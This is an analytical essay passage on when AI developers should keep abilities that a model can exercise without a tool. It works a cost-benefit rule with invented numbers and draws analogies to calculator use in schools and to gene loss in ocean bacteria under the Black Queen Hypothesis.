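Suppose $d$ is 5 and $c$ is 0.02 in some unit of money (both numbers are invented). If the tool fails in 1% of uses, then over 1,000 uses the ability costs 20 and avoids damage worth 50, so the developer should keep it. If the tool fails in 0.1% of uses, the ability still costs 20 but avoids only 5, so the developer should drop it. The cost equals the avoided damage at $q = c/d = 0.004$, or one failure in 250 uses.

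The value of $d$ depends on how the tool fails. A model that can do the task alone will do it when the tool is missing, but when the tool returns a false answer, the model also has to reject that answer, and often it doesn't. In Yang and colleagues' search tests, models adopted roughly 80% of false answers when they couldn't answer alone and 56% when they could, so at best the ability avoided the damage in about a quarter of cases. If $d$ therefore falls from 5 to 1.2, the tool has to fail about once in 60 uses before the ability is worth keeping.

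Cheng and colleagues' fine-tuning experiment gives a rough idea of the real cost for mathematical reasoning. Compared with training only on tool-using solutions, the mixed training added 14.9 points without the interpreter and took away 0.5 points with it. If every right answer is worth the same, the mixed version does better overall when

$$14.9\,q > 0.5\,(1-q)$$

By this calculation, the unaided ability is worth keeping if the interpreter is missing in more than about 3% of uses. Half a point is well within chance on a test of that size, so the true threshold could be zero or much higher than 3%. If the mixed training had really lowered the score with the interpreter by 3 points, the threshold would be about 17%. The calculation also leaves out the cost of producing written solutions. Still, the later reinforcement learning on both forms of each problem improved the model on most tests,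 with and without the interpreter, so $c$ is probably small for this ability.

### What the rule leaves out

The rule treats failures as separate events that each do the same damage. In the invented example, keeping the ability isn't worthwhile if the tool fails in 0.1% of uses. But if those failures all happen in one outage that hits every competing product, and each failure does damage of 50 instead of 5, keeping the ability prevents an average of 0.05 in damage per use. That makes it worth keeping, although the tool is no less reliable.

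A developer may also underestimate $q$, because the log shows a call that returns an error as a failure but a silent tool error as a success. To count silent errors, the developer has to check a sample of results against something else.

Other remedies lower $d$. If a model can tell the user that its search engine is down, and the user can wait an hour, then being able to answer without it saves only an hour's delay. In an artificial setting, Lv and colleagues trained a small model to decline almost every task that a fatal error had made impossible. This training may be easier than teaching a model the facts, but it doesn't help a user who needs the answer at once.

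The rule also ignores who bears $c$ and $d$. The developer bears most of $c$ and the users bear most of $d$, so a developer who counts only its own costs will drop abilities that its users would have paid to keep. A single model also serves people with very different needs. A wrong date in a pub quiz matters far less than a wrong dose of medicine, so an average value of $d$ fits neither case.

Finally, abilities support one another. A model that loses arithmetic might also get worse at estimation, which it needs to check the calculator's answers. A developer who considers each ability separately could give up several, each for a small gain, and end up with a model that can't check its tools' output.

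### Calculators in schools

Teachers faced a similar choice when pocket calculators became cheap. Ray Hembree (1984), in *Model for meta-analysis of research in education*, combined 529 measured effects from 79 research reports on pupils from kindergarten through high school. Using calculators alongside ordinary teaching improved the average student's pencil-and-paper skills in every grade except Grade 4, where sustained use appeared to damage basic skills. Hembree and his adviser, Donald Dessart, published the analysis in 1986.

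Aimee Ellington's *Effects of hand-held calculators on precollege students in mathematics classes* (2000) updated this work with 53 later studies. It separated tests that allowed calculators from tests that didn't, so the second group measures unaided loss against a control. On those tests, students who had used calculators in class solved problems better than students who hadn't. Average students up to Grade 8 and high-ability students in all grades did routine operations about as well whether or not they had used calculators in class. Low-ability students and average high school students did them better if they had learned with pencil and paper.

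This seems encouraging for tool training, though the students were still getting traditional lessons. They were like the models that practised each problem with and without an interpreter, which mostly kept their unaided scores too. Neither result supports giving up unaided practice. The Grade 4 result might even count against it, if calculators did harm because nine- and ten-year-olds were still learning the operations that the calculators performed. Hembree's summary doesn't give a cause, so this is a guess, but it would match the small lookup models that never learned common facts because a database supplied them from the start.

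The comparison between students and models is weakest on later effects. Ellington had too little data for significant results on whether students retained their skills, and couldn't analyse whether they transferred them to new problems. Students also forget skills they stop practising, while a model whose training has ended does not.

Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, point out that a calculator takes over only the calculation, while generative AI can take over the composition of an argument. They are writing about people, but models' tools differ in a similar way. A model that uses a calculator for one multiplication still has to decide what to multiply, while a model that gives the whole problem to a sub-agent decides much less. The researchers also cite work on pilots, whose manual skills largely survived automation while their ability to diagnose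 failures declined. If that pattern held for models, developers would need to train the skill itself and the ability to check tools separately.

### Genes that bacteria lose

Giving up an ability was a success for *Prochlorococcus*, one of the most abundant microbes in the ocean. It has no gene for catalase-peroxidase, an enzyme that breaks down hydrogen peroxide. Sunlight produces peroxide in seawater, and a few hours of sunlight produce enough in sterile water to kill a pure culture. *Prochlorococcus* survives in the ocean because other microbes remove the peroxide. Peroxide passes easily through cell membranes, so a microbe that protects itself also removes peroxide from the water around it.

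Morris, Lenski and Zinser (2012), in *The Black Queen Hypothesis*, proposed that evolution often produces this kind of dependence. They named the idea after the queen of spades in the card game Hearts, a costly card that players try to avoid, although someone has to end up with it. If $Q_A$ is the amount of a scarce nutrient that the ancestor needs per cell and $Q_M$ the amount that the mutant without the gene needs, the benefit of losing the gene is

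$$B = \frac{Q_A - Q_M}{Q_A}$$

The enzyme contains a lot of iron, and *Prochlorococcus* needs about 0.2% less iron without it, so $B$ is about 0.002. The cost depends on the neighbours. Let $k$ be the rate of peroxide removal that the mutant gets from its surroundings and from any activity of its own, and $k_M$ the rate it needs to grow at full speed. For a mutant that can't survive alone, a simple version of the model gives

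$$C = \frac{k_M - k}{k_M}$$

The mutant spreads when $B > C$. $B$ corresponds to $c$ in the break-even rule and $C$ to $q \times d$, so this is the condition for dropping the ability. Since $B$ is so small, the neighbours have to supply at least 99.8% of the removal the mutant needs. When they do, even a tiny saving is enough for the mutant to take over. Morris and colleagues calculate that it would make up 99% of a population of 10²⁵ cells in less than 125 years.

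Gene loss among microbes limits itself. As cells that remove peroxide become rarer, losing the gene does more harm, until the harm cancels the benefit. *Limits to the evolution of metabolic dependency in spatially structured microbial communities* describes such a limit in the gut bacterium *E. coli*. Mutants that couldn't make an amino acid gained an advantage only when researchers added amino acids or when leakage from normal neighbours passed a threshold, and mutants that grew in clusters used up the little that was available. Software may have no such limit. A calculator works as well for a million models as for one, so developers get no gradual warning that too many models depend on it. Models could still overload a shared tool, much as the clusters used up the amino acids, if one search provider failed and all its customers switched to the next.

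*Prochlorococcus* is also protected by several kinds of organisms. *Rival phytoplankton contribute to the cross protection of Prochlorococcus from oxidative stress* reports that competing phytoplankton help remove the peroxide, along with the bacteria that researchers first credited. A product that relies on a single search engine is much more vulnerable.

*Ecological dependencies and the illusion of cooperation in microbial communities* explains that the protectors in these communities help other species inadvertently, so they have no reason to stop. A company that sells search results, however, can raise its price or close the service.

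The largest difference is that developers choose, while natural selection favours whatever saves iron now, even if the protectors later disappear. Reversing the loss is also easier for a developer. Bacteria can regain a lost gene from other species, though Morris and colleagues take the absence of this gene from every sequenced *Prochlorococcus* as a sign that regaining it would bring no net benefit. But a lineage has to wait for the right gene to arrive, whereas a developer can reload last year's weights in an afternoon, if somebody kept them and the software around them still works.
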